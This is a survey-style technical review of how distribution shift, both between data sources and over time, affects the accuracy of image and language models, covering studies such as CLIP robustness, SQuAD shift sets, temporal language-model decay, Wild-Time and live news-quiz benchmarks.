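accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

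The probit transform undoes Φ and leaves (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1), which is linear in skill. Since this holds for each test set, the transformed accuracies on any two sets also lie on a line. For example, if σ is 1 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a model with skill 1.2 falls from 80% to 69%, and that of a model with skill 1.8 falls from 90% to 82%. The only change here is that the images are harder for every model, so a linear relationship doesn't prove that the new inputs differ in kind from the old ones.

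Miller, Taori and colleagues proposed another explanation, which also shows how a model could leave the line. They imagine two classes of points in a space with many dimensions, separated by a linear classifier. Under the shift, the distance of the class centres from the origin is multiplied by a, the spread of the points changes from r to c · r, and the centres move a distance b in some random direction. The accuracies then satisfy

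probit(acc_shift) = (a/c) · probit(acc_std) + (b/(c · r)) · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the random direction and the direction the classifier relies on. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it, so cos φ is close to zero and only the line remains. With a/c = 0.7, for example, a model with 90% standard accuracy should get 81.5% on the shifted test, whatever method produced it. To do clearly better, a model must have learned something about the direction of the shift, and Miller, Taori and colleagues note that training on other data could teach it that.

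Networks trained first on ImageNet and then on satellite images did better on both satellite tests but stayed on the same line relating accuracy on one test to accuracy on the other. With wildlife photographs, the same procedure produced a separate line. The researchers conjecture that ImageNet's many camera angles prepare a model for new wildlife cameras, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly above.

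### CLIP and its training data

CLIP was the first model to score far above the ImageNet line. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and their captions from the web. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match, so it can classify ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet's labels. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), this "zero-shot" method shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. CLIP models lost about 6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet models.

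CLIP differed from earlier models in so many ways that the cause of its robustness was unclear. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the amount of training data, its source, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing and the training objective. Earlier experiments had ruled out the amount, since training on random subsets of a dataset left effective robustness unchanged.

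To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained one model on the images with this text and another on the same images with ordinary category labels. Both followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so captions alone were evidently not the cause of CLIP's robustness. Starting with the text component of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

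They next kept CLIP-style data but removed nearly all the language. They used YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, because CLIP models trained on it are also robust. They first trained a network on about 15 million of its images without any text, then trained it to recognize ImageNet's categories using the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one category. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

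Changing the test phrases in over a hundred ways sometimes raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. Models trained on ImageNet with objectives similar to CLIP's had little or no effective robustness. The remaining possible explanation was the source of the training images, and Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more varied training data. Captions helped indirectly by letting developers use images that nobody had sorted into categories.

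*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern for a wider range of models. CLIP models trained on any of six large collections from the web were robust to shifts from ImageNet, but those trained on ImageNet images with captions were not. Further training on ImageNet reduced the first group's robustness, although some of the advantage remained.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP does well on shifted test images because its large training collection contains similar pictures. It removed training images that resembled the test sets more closely than ImageNet's own images do. The retrained models lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet models of similar standard accuracy. Near-copies therefore cannot explain most of CLIP's performance, but it is still unclear which property of varied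 data does. The result is also compatible with Shi and colleagues' finding that CLIP's average advantage disappears once the baseline includes a standard test matched to CLIP's training data, since such a baseline should remove any advantage that comes from the training source.

In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally not on the benchmark's other tests. Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to artificial changes seldom carries over to natural ones, and CLIP's robustness to natural shifts generally did not carry over to artificial ones either.

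### Reading tests with new passages

Miller, Krauth and colleagues applied this design to language with four new test sets for SQuAD, whose original passages come from Wikipedia. One used new Wikipedia passages, and the others used New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Mechanical Turk workers wrote and answered the questions under nearly the same instructions, interface and pay as for the original, so the sets differed mainly in the source of their passages. Since each passage contains the answer, a model needs to recall few facts.

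The researchers ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, with the same settings as in the original submissions, and also took the test themselves. The table shows how far average F1 scores fell from those on the original SQuAD questions:

| Source of passages | Models' drop (F1 points) | Humans' drop (F1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia passages | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
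| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia set tests whether models had been tuned to the old test. Later models showed no sign of falling behind on it, which they would have done if several years of competition had fitted them to the old questions. A separate comparison, between the hidden test set and SQuAD's public development set, showed what overfitting would look like. The development set includes answers, and developers use it while building models. Nearly all models scored about the same on both sets, but developers had trained the three exceptions directly on the development questions.

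Models scored only slightly lower on the new Wikipedia set, so most of their drop on Reddit and Amazon must come from the passages. Human scores, by contrast, fell almost as much on the new Wikipedia passages as on Amazon reviews. Better models had smaller drops. On Amazon reviews, an early model called BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 56.2, and XLNet, one of the strongest in 2019, fell from 95.1 to 81.7. The human average fell from 95.1 to 92.1.

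It is less clear why the models did worse on the reviews. About a fifth of the Reddit and Amazon questions required some world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage's, compared with 8% in SQuAD. But Miller, Krauth and colleagues found that differences in the kinds of reasoning required explained practically none of the drop. Differences in sentence structure and answer type explained only a small part.

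The study also shows that testing only one model can make a shift look more severe than it is. One version of XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times set, several times the average drop, and 40 points on the stricter measure that requires an exact match with a reference answer. Other versions of XLNet did not have this problem, and converting unusual characters and punctuation to a standard form did not fix it.

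Extra training data had mixed effects here too. Some models came from a 2019 contest whose entrants trained on six question-answering datasets. The best of them, Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon text than any model trained only on SQuAD. It was also well above the line, but many others stayed close to it.

### Robustness methods that stay on the line

Awadalla and colleagues tested models ranging from 11 million to 175 billion parameters on these four test sets and eleven others, with passages from sources such as school textbooks, medical articles and film plots. Among models fully trained on SQuAD, neither network design nor size had a clear effect on effective robustness. The researchers also tried updating only a small share of a model's parameters, to try to preserve its more general abilities, but these models followed the same trend.

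So did RXF and FreeLB, two robustness methods that train models to withstand small disturbances. This matches what Taori and colleagues found with images, where on natural shifts most robustness methods did no better than ordinary training. RXF and FreeLB may still help with the disturbances they target, or raise accuracy on both kinds of test, but they did not make performance depend less on the source of the text.

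Most of the models above the trend had little or no training on SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of SQuAD examples used to train GPT models from 16 to 1,024, standard performance rose and effective robustness fell. CLIP changed in the same direction after further training on ImageNet. Training on a single source may teach a model habits that work only on that source, or it may mainly raise the score on the matching standard test, which raises the score expected on other test sets.

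Results also varied widely among the 15 datasets included in the averages. On DROP, whose questions require steps such as counting and arithmetic, scores rose quickly only among models that scored above about 70 on SQuAD. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with web search results, most prompted models had no advantage. Unlike the four sets by Miller, Krauth and colleagues, these datasets differ in how people wrote the questions and what skills the questions require, so their results cannot isolate the effect of the passages.

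Another approach is to adapt the model after release. In *Robust Question Answering against Distribution Shifts with Test-Time Adaptation*, Ye, Ding and colleagues (2023) had a SQuAD model answer each batch of questions and then update itself on them without seeing the correct answers. The simplest version makes the model more confident in its own predictions, which can reinforce its mistakes, so their method trains the model to match a second copy that changes very slowly or not at all. They tested on corrupted text, other languages and other subject areas. Adaptation did about as well as robustness training before release, and combining the two did better than either, although some robustness training methods were ineffective. These comparisons use total scores rather than effective robustness, so they do not conflict with Awadalla and colleagues' results.

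### Current models

It is harder to say what counts as another source for newer models. The SQuAD models had learned the task from Wikipedia passages, so a Reddit post clearly came from elsewhere. A 2026 language model has probably been trained on forum posts, product reviews and news, and perhaps on these test sets, which have been public for years. A small drop in performance from Wikipedia to Reddit would show that the model handles both kinds of text, but not how it would handle a source absent from its training data.

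The 2026 results on models that handle images agree with the older ones. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, like Taori and colleagues' experiments, found that robustness training mostly failed to help on natural variations. *OODBench* suggests that image difficulty, which complicated the ImageNetV2 results, does not explain every failure on out-of-distribution images.

Evidence on current language models is less clear. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* reports a large average loss in performance, but that average combines shifts between user groups and regions with shifts between time periods, so it does not measure how much of the loss is due to time.

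### Keeping time out of the comparison

The earlier experiments avoided that problem by limiting the effects of time as far as possible. Recht and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet's own period partly because categories such as "car" and "cell phone" had changed in appearance since the late 2000s. Miller, Krauth and colleagues took their Wikipedia text from around June 2016, when SQuAD was released, so that changes in language would not affect the result. Their newspaper articles were from 2015 and their Reddit posts from January 2016. The 14-point drop on Reddit is therefore good evidence that the models generalised poorly to another kind of writing, but almost no evidence of how they would do on Wikipedia passages written five years later.

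A drop in accuracy between sources also doesn't give a rate of decay, because sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and Amazon have no natural order. Measuring a model's accuracy one, two and three years after training can show whether it falls steadily, suddenly or not at all.

The satellite task in WILDS includes a gap in time, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. However, the shifted score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it performs worst, so a low score may reflect new buildings and roads, poor coverage of that region in the training data, or both. Separating these causes requires test sets from the same source that differ only in date. Wild-Time, a benchmark from 2022, takes this approach for several tasks.

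## Experiments that vary the time between training and test data

Researchers can hold the data source fixed and either test one model on several later periods or train models on different periods and test them all on the same one. Doing both produces a grid of results, with a row for each training period and a column for each test period. The training and test periods match on the diagonal, and the gap between them grows with distance from it.

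### Language models up to two years out of date

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained language models in pairs. Both models in a pair had the same design (Transformer-XL, with 287 million parameters) and were trained on the same amount of text from the same source. One was trained only on documents published up to September 2017. The training data for the other, the control, also included some documents from the test period, 2018 and 2019, but none of the test documents. Each test set had 1,000 documents for every month of those two years.

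The control is necessary because some months are harder to predict than others. Months with longer documents, for example, have higher perplexity (the measure of how badly a model predicts a text) however recent the model is. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore compared the two models on the same months:

| Source | Perplexity of control | Perplexity of older model | Increase | Share of control's training documents from 2018–2019 |
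|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (news) | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| arXiv (scientific abstracts) | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% | 14.5% |

The gap widened over the 24 months on all three sources. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger increase on CustomNews, 16%, to its control, which was a more demanding comparison than the WMT control because over a third of its training documents came from the test period. The 16% figure is therefore not a general measure of how fast models become outdated.

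Common nouns accounted for most of the overall trend in the WMT news because there are so many of them, but performance deteriorated fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The older model did badly on the names of politicians whose positions changed during the test period, such as "Bolsonaro" and "Pompeo". Its predictions also worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics.

Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 "emerging new words", such as "Novichok", which were common in the test articles but absent from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The older model's perplexity was 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. The second time, it was 76 if the first occurrence was still in the text available to the model, and over 2,700 if it was not. The model could evidently copy an unfamiliar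 name it had just read, even though it could not have predicted its first appearance.

The same difference appeared in closed-book question answering. Lazaridou and colleagues wrote 438 questions about who held a given government office in a given month, and trained models on news up to each year from 2012 to 2019. Models whose training text ended earlier were much less accurate on questions about 2019. A missing year of training text made no difference in a reading test on news articles from 2009, because the articles contained the answers. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both had an F1 score of 0.47.

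A larger model with 448 million parameters had 5.5% lower perplexity, but its disadvantage relative to the control grew just as fast. By late 2019, the smaller control was better than this larger, older model. Continuing to train the older model on new articles as they appeared slowed the deterioration but made it worse at predicting older text.

### Images, headlines and hospital records

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to classification, with six tasks from five timestamped datasets. Its satellite task uses the same images as the one in WILDS, but averages scores over all regions of the world instead of using only the score for the worst region.

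| Task | Years covered | Score on training period | Score on later period | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in school yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
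| Subject category of an arXiv paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

The scores are accuracies, except that deaths use AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. All the scores in the table come from Eval-Fix, the main test procedure, which trains on everything up to a single date and tests on everything after it. A second procedure, Eval-Stream, imitates a developer who updates a model regularly. If R(t, j) is the score on period j of the model available at time t, Eval-Stream reports

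average = mean of R(t, t+1), …, R(t, t+K), taken over all t

where K is the number of future periods to test. Both procedures also report the score in the worst period.

*Wild-Time*'s abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. Some are also imprecise, such as the drop for hospital deaths, where the later score had a standard deviation of 9 points across three training runs. The satellite test images come from different places as well as later years, so the 4-point drop on them may not be entirely due to time.

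Yao and colleagues included only datasets on which performance fell substantially and gradually, so their results show that performance can fall considerably over time in very different fields, but not how often it does. The decline was not always steady. In the yearbook task, models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, even though the later portraits were further in time from the training data.

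Some of the change is concept shift. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase that once suggested a paper on computer security and later became more common in machine learning. The dates can also mislead. Thomas and colleagues point out that the year attached to each arXiv paper is when its record was last updated, not when the authors first submitted it.

None of the 13 methods that Yao and colleagues compared was consistently better than the others or than standard training. Updating a model on each year in turn raised accuracy on later arXiv titles from 45.9% to 50.3% but lowered it on later satellite images from 54.1% to 44.3%. Methods designed to find patterns that hold in every period mostly did not clearly help. Special training helped just as little with most of the shifts between sources described in the previous section.

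### Continual training on the web

In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) dated 12.7 billion captioned web images from 2014 to 2022 by the first Common Crawl snapshot in which each appeared. They used some of these images to test how well models matched images with their captions. They compared OpenAI's CLIP models, whose training data ended in 2020, with newer models from the open-source OpenCLIP project, some of which had data up to 2022. OpenAI's models did markedly worse on image-caption pairs from 2021–2022 than on pairs from 2014–2016, but the newer models did not. On the 2021–2022 pairs, OpenAI's models were about 8% less accurate than the newer ones.

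The newer models did equally well on both periods, so the later pairs were probably no harder. The two groups of models differed in more than the date of their data, but the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19, which suggests that the older models lacked knowledge. The gap was only about 1% when the models sorted images into ImageNet's categories, though it reached about 4% for motor vehicles. On images from Flickr, the two groups were similarly robust.

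The standard ImageNet shifts gave almost the opposite result, with OpenAI's models appearing slightly more robust than the newer ones. Images in tests such as ImageNetV2 come from a fixed period, so a model can be robust to the change of source in these tests even if its training data has no examples of recent things.

To study how language models change as developers update them, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, divided web text into 114 monthly sets, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on one month after another. They tested the model from each month on the text of every month. When they trained only on new text, the model did well on the current month but forgot much of the older web within a few years. Distribution shift can therefore reduce an updated model's performance on old text as well as new.

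Mixing in older text, known as replay, largely solved this problem. The best results came from splitting each month's training equally between new text and text from all earlier months, and lowering the maximum learning rate over successive updates. This nearly matched the perplexity of a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Giving every month an equal share, which left less than 1% of the last month's update for new text, did worse on current text.

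The best balance also depended on the subject. Replay improved results on mathematics questions and on documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library. It worsened results on Stack Overflow's programming questions and on documentation for PyTorch, a library that changes faster. A year's gap between training and test data therefore causes more shift in some subjects than in others.

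### One model for each year of web text

In October 2026, Thomas and colleagues published the most direct test of how the length of time between training and test data affects model performance. For each of three web collections, they trained a separate model on each year's text, then tested it on text from every year in the collection. Every model had 411 million parameters and trained on 8.2 billion tokens with the same settings.

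They write L(s, t) for the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Raw losses are not comparable between test years because some years' text is harder to predict. Thomas and colleagues therefore calculate the excess loss:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(t, t) is the loss on year t of the model trained on that same year. Suppose a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.00 on 2015 text and 3.30 on 2023 text, while a model trained on 2023 text has a loss of 3.20 on 2023 text. Then ΔL(2015, 2023) is 3.30 − 3.20 = 0.10, and the other 0.20 of the first model's rise in loss comes from the difficulty of the 2023 text. The two models have the same design and amount of training, so the subtraction cancels whatever makes the text harder for both.

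An excess loss of 0.10 means perplexity is exp(0.10) ≈ 1.11 times that of the model trained on the right year. Lazaridou and colleagues' control has a similar role to L(t, t), and their 16% increase in perplexity corresponds to a loss difference of about 0.15.

In all three collections, excess loss was lowest when the training and test years were close and rose smoothly as they moved apart. For each pair of years, Thomas and colleagues also compared the earlier model on the later text with the later model on the earlier text. The earlier model did worse, and this is the situation developers always face. One likely reason is that text from 2022 discusses the events of 2014, but nobody in 2014 could have written about the events of 2022.

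Changes in how Common Crawl collects pages may explain part of this asymmetry. The sharpest yearly change in subject matter came in 2017, when the archive widened its coverage. Models trained on the wider collection have probably seen more kinds of website, which would help them with older text more than older models' training helps with newer text. The comparison cannot separate this effect from changes in the web itself. Text written by language models may also have contributed to recent shift. A detector's estimate of the amount of such text rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the longer trends had begun years earlier.

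Thomas and colleagues also tested whether developers should prefer recent text. On general web text and medical abstracts, models trained on only the last five years usually predicted the next year's text better than models trained on all earlier years, but the two showed no clear difference on scientific preprints. They then gave the models a small amount of further training on medical abstracts or preprints from a single year. Abstracts from the latest year always gave the best results on the following year's text, but the latest preprints did so in only 12 of 18 cases.

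A further experiment used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, tuned to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. Taking all the labelled examples from the latest year, rather than the same number from all earlier years, raised accuracy on the next year's vulnerabilities by an average of 2.6 points. The average gain was positive for every combination of year and number of examples. Since the model and the amount of data were the same, this is good evidence that the age of the examples mattered.

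### How benchmark scores go out of date

The second half of Thomas and colleagues' study measures how well a model's score on one year's questions predicts its score on a later year's. They tested 19 open models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, on 12 dated datasets covering subjects such as medicine, finance, patents and law. The prediction errors grew steadily as the gap between the two sets of questions widened from one year to eight, and the largest errors grew the most.

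Benchmarks usually pool questions from all years into one score. For a model that scored 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 on five successive years, the average is 64. If it scores 70 on the next year's questions, the average is wrong by 6 points and the latest score by only 2. The table compares these methods with Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model, by their average errors in points:

| Basis of the prediction | Error for next year | Error for next month |
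|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Latest score only | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using only the latest score cut the error of yearly predictions by about a third, but that is only about one point. For monthly predictions, combining several recent scores worked better than using the latest alone, probably because a single month's score is noisier than a single year's.

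A small improvement in prediction can change which model a developer chooses. On the *Wild-Time* task of classifying arXiv papers, the pooled average ranked Llama 3.1 70B first in all 11 years that Thomas and colleagues tried to predict, but Qwen3 32B with extended reasoning was the best model in 10 of them. Across all the datasets, yearly methods that accounted for dates roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

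A model's score from the latest month predicted its next month's score better than the pooled average did, but was worse for identifying which model would do best. This was because much of the prediction error was common to all the models. If the next month's questions are easier, every prediction is too low, but the ranking stays the same. After Thomas and colleagues removed this common error, the latest score's advantage over the pooled average fell from 20% to 3%.

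Scores can rise or fall as test data gets newer. Two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Luna, improved on StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles, which they answered closed-book, but declined on SCIDOCA, where a model must match the citations in a passage to a list of papers. All the StreamingQA articles date from August 2007 to December 2020, and Sol's knowledge extends into 2026, so crossing the training cutoff cannot explain its rising scores. One possible explanation is that the web contains more about the news of 2020 than about that of 2007.

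SCIDOCA's papers date from 2012 to 2025, so the decline on it is not evidence of a cutoff effect in Sol either. The task supplies the title and abstract of every candidate, so it requires little recall. The candidates include every paper the source cites, and later questions could be harder because reference lists have grown. These tests have no equivalent of L(t, t), so a trend in the scores could reflect changes in the questions, in what the model knows about each period, or both.

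The same pattern appeared when two Gemma 3 models judged whether Reddit posts, each pairing an image with a title, were genuine or fake. Their accuracy rose across posts from 2012 to 2019, all well before the models' August 2024 cutoff. Again, the older the posts, the less well accuracy on them predicted accuracy on later posts.

Recent scores were even more useful on LiveCodeBench, which groups programming problems by release month. For 28 models, predicting from the latest month instead of the pooled average reduced the error from 15.5 to 8.5 points, or by 45%. The reduction was still 39% when Thomas and colleagues used only months after each model's training cutoff, for both the predictions and the scores behind them, so crossing the cutoff cannot fully explain the improvement. The remaining 8.5 points may be mostly chance. With 1,055 problems spread over 24 months, the score of a model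 with a constant true accuracy of 60% would typically change by about 8 points from one month to the next.

### Changes in what users ask

The tasks in these datasets are fixed, but what people want from a deployed model can also change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* studies such changes using WildChat, a collection of prompts that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. The researchers sorted the English prompts by date into 12 equal groups. They tuned one model on prompts and responses up to an earlier date, and an "oracle" model on the same number of prompts and responses from a longer period that included the test group. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o then judged which model better answered new prompts from the test group.

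Across 64 such comparisons, the older model lost 44% of the time, won 37% and tied 16%. It tended to lose more often as the gap grew. The effect is much smaller than in the study overall, where an average of 73% of answers lost to the oracle's. That average doesn't mean quality fell by 73%, and most of it comes from shifts between groups of users (87% lost) and between places (88%).

The comparison over time was milder because its oracle also learned from the earlier months. The two models' training prompts therefore came partly from the same period, while in the other comparisons they came from entirely different groups or places. The size of the measured shift does not explain the results. By the study's main measure of similarity, prompts from different times differed slightly more than prompts from different user groups, but losses were half as frequent.

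The researchers also read 30 pairs of prompts from different periods. The later prompts tended to be longer and more specific, with detailed formatting instructions, while the earlier ones were more casual. Users may have learned what the models could do. However, the training responses came from various OpenAI models, so if the mix changed during the year, the oracle could also have benefited from better examples. The study is good evidence that real prompts change within a year, but weaker evidence that this change alone caused the losses.

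### From small models to frontier ones

The controlled experiments can establish cause because researchers trained otherwise similar models on text from different dates. The effect was in the same direction for news, scientific abstracts and three web collections. The largest models are probably affected at least somewhat, since they too learn from text written before people use them.

No frontier developer would choose a gap as long as that between 2014 training text and 2024 test text. Frontier models train on many years of text at once, and developers usually replace them within a year or two, so the most relevant results are those for test text written soon after the latest training text, where excess loss is smallest. Lazaridou and colleagues found that increasing model size did not slow the deterioration, but their larger model was only 60% larger than the original, which is too small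 an increase to support conclusions about models hundreds of times larger.

Outsiders can test a frontier model such as GPT-5.6 Sol on questions from any year, but they cannot train a copy of it on text that ends in 2020 to serve as a control. They can compare it with a model that has a different training cutoff, as Garg and colleagues did with CLIP, but two commercial models usually differ in many other ways. The best available evidence about frontier models therefore shows how their scores vary with time but does not establish why.

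Average loss is also a poor measure of a model's knowledge of recent events, because it counts every word equally. When Lazaridou and colleagues continued training their older WMT model on new articles, its overall perplexity fell by only about 1%, from 22.45 to 22.17, but its perplexity on the emerging words fell by 40%. Those words include many of the names needed to answer questions about the news, so a model can get much better or worse at answering such questions with little change in its average loss.

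## Questions about events after the training cutoff

Questions about the news directly test whether a model has learned those names. Evaluators need new questions regularly because each new model has usually learned from more recent text than the last.

### A weekly news quiz

*REALTIME QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) took its questions from existing weekly news quizzes by CNN, The Week and USA Today, each with about ten multiple-choice questions on current events. The researchers collected the questions with a script and posted all 30 or so at 3 am GMT every Saturday. They also searched Google for each question, limited to articles from the same three outlets, and shared the top ten results. Entrants could use these results or do their own searches, and had a week to submit answers before the next set appeared. A team could also test a system on past weeks if it used only data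 available before each week's deadline. A model trained after a deadline breaks this rule, even if its searches are restricted to earlier articles.

Kasai and colleagues ran six systems of their own from June 17, 2022 to June 2, 2023, on 1,470 questions in total. The best of them used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of the time. To make it choose among the options, they scored each option c by the average log-probability that GPT-3 assigned to its tokens:

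score(c) = (1/|c|) · Σ log P(cᵢ | prompt, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

Here |c| is the number of tokens in the option, and averaging keeps long options from scoring lower just because of their length. The option with the highest score counted as GPT-3's answer, so the model could not decline to answer. In the open-book version, the prompt also contained the title, date and first two paragraphs of each of five articles. The other systems used T5 and BART, two smaller models. All figures in the table are percentages.

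| Documents supplied | Model | Four options | One option replaced by "none of the above" | Own words, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | T5 | 39.1 | 35.3 | 9.7 |
| None | GPT-3 | 44.9 | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | BART | 27.4 | 24.8 | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia, December 2018 | GPT-3 | 43.9 | 35.8 | 13.3 |
| Web search | BART | 46.9 | 37.9 | 17.5 |
| Web search | GPT-3 | 66.5 | 58.4 | 34.6 |

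The old copy of Wikipedia did not help GPT-3. The one-point difference from its closed-book score is well within the sampling error of about ±2.5 points on each figure. Web search added over 20 points and raised BART from near chance to slightly above closed-book GPT-3, a far larger model.

When "none of the above" replaced a randomly chosen option, GPT-3's score with web search fell from 66.5% to 58.4%. The replaced option was the correct one in about a quarter of the questions, so a model that never picked "none of the above" would have lost about 17 points there and regained a few where the replacement removed a tempting wrong option. GPT-3 therefore seems to have picked "none of the above" correctly sometimes, but not reliably. The original questions are easy for people using Google; the researchers answered 300 of them this way and got 96.7% right.

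### Why closed-book models beat chance

Guessing among four options should give 25%, yet GPT-3 scored 44.9% without any documents. Some questions need no recent knowledge. In the week that Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, for example, a quiz asked what year the browser first appeared. Kasai and colleagues put the share of such questions at 10 to 12%. If GPT-3 had known the answer to every one of them and guessed the rest, it would have scored at most

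0.12 + 0.88 · 0.25 = 34%

This accounts for 9 of the 20 points above chance. The other 11 must come from questions about new events, where a model can rule out implausible options or choose the most likely one. When asked which national park had evacuated visitors after historic rainfall, closed-book GPT-3 answered "Yosemite". The correct answer was Yellowstone, but the guess was sensible, and sensible guesses would be right more often with four options to choose from. Without options, GPT-3's exact-match score was 15.3%, not far above the share of questions that need no recent knowledge.

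Current models can sometimes answer correctly without being given answer options. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers reported for the models in the study. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without search. Some of these answers may be good inferences, such as naming the natural successor to an office. But the *FinCutBench* tests showed signs that GPT-5.6 Sol's training data included events up to four months after its stated cutoff, so if Luna is similar, it may have recalled some of the 24 answers from training.

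### Errors in searching and errors in reading

An open-book system can fail because the search missed the answer or because the model misread what the search returned. Kasai and colleagues sorted the free-form answers that GPT-3 gave with web search during the first six weeks. They judged 52% correct, 34% wrong because of retrieval and 13% wrong because of reading. The search had therefore found adequate evidence for about 65% of the questions, and GPT-3 answered four out of five of those correctly. Exact matching counted only 28.7% of answers as correct over the same weeks, so it rejected almost half of the answers that people accepted.

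One retrieval error came in July 2022, when a quiz asked which head of state had announced his resignation that week. The expected answer was Boris Johnson (strictly a head of government). Google returned five articles, all older and about other people, including Andrew Cuomo, who had resigned as governor of New York in 2021. GPT-3 answered "Andrew Cuomo". A careful reader would have noticed the dates and said that the articles did not contain the answer.

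Accuracy held steady or improved when the search was run up to about 24 hours after the questions appeared, then fell substantially with longer delays. Many questions use phrases such as "this week", which a search engine will match less well to the right week as time passes. Adding dates to the question and the articles raised open-book accuracy from 65.9% to 69.3%, but adding the date to the question lowered closed-book accuracy from 45.8% to 39.7%. Both effects are uncertain because those six weeks had only about 180 questions.

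### Old quizzes and automated new ones

Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested in *NEOQA* whether RealTime QA questions still required a search three years after the project began. They gave GPT-4 Turbo 1,548 of the original questions and 660 from quizzes published between January and September 2024, without any documents. The model's accuracy was higher on the older questions and dropped sharply around March 2023, about nine months before its reported December 2023 cutoff. Accuracy stayed above 25% even on the latest quizzes.

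Glockner and colleagues attribute the early drop to an effective cutoff earlier than the stated one, though they acknowledge that differences between the quizzes could explain some of it. Either way, GPT-4 Turbo could recall many answers that GPT-3 had needed to look up. Most of the first year's questions fall before the drop, so testing a newer model with search on them no longer shows whether the search helped. The same problem affects other benchmarks that reuse these questions, such as DecodingTrust, a 2023 suite of trustworthiness tests.

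*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process of producing new questions, so they no longer have to depend on journalists. It collects the past 24 hours of articles from about 30 outlets and uses GPT-4.1 to write five multiple-choice questions on each. GPT-4.1 then checks every question and discards any that are vague or refer to "the article". A run on March 22, 2025 produced 2,350 questions, more than RealTime QA published in a year, for about $4.21. This nearly removes the sampling error of a 30-question quiz, although questions about the same article are not independent. The questions cover only events that have already happened, unlike those in Daily Oracle and ForecastBench, which require predictions.

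Generating the questions automatically caused quality problems. Human reviewers passed 92% of 200 questions from a later run on clarity, but only 66% when they also required the answer to depend on that day's news. One rejected question was about when the boxer George Foreman was born. GPT-4.1 was instructed to write questions that only a reader of the article could answer, but a model cannot easily identify which facts in a news story are new, and the reviewers often disagreed about this too.

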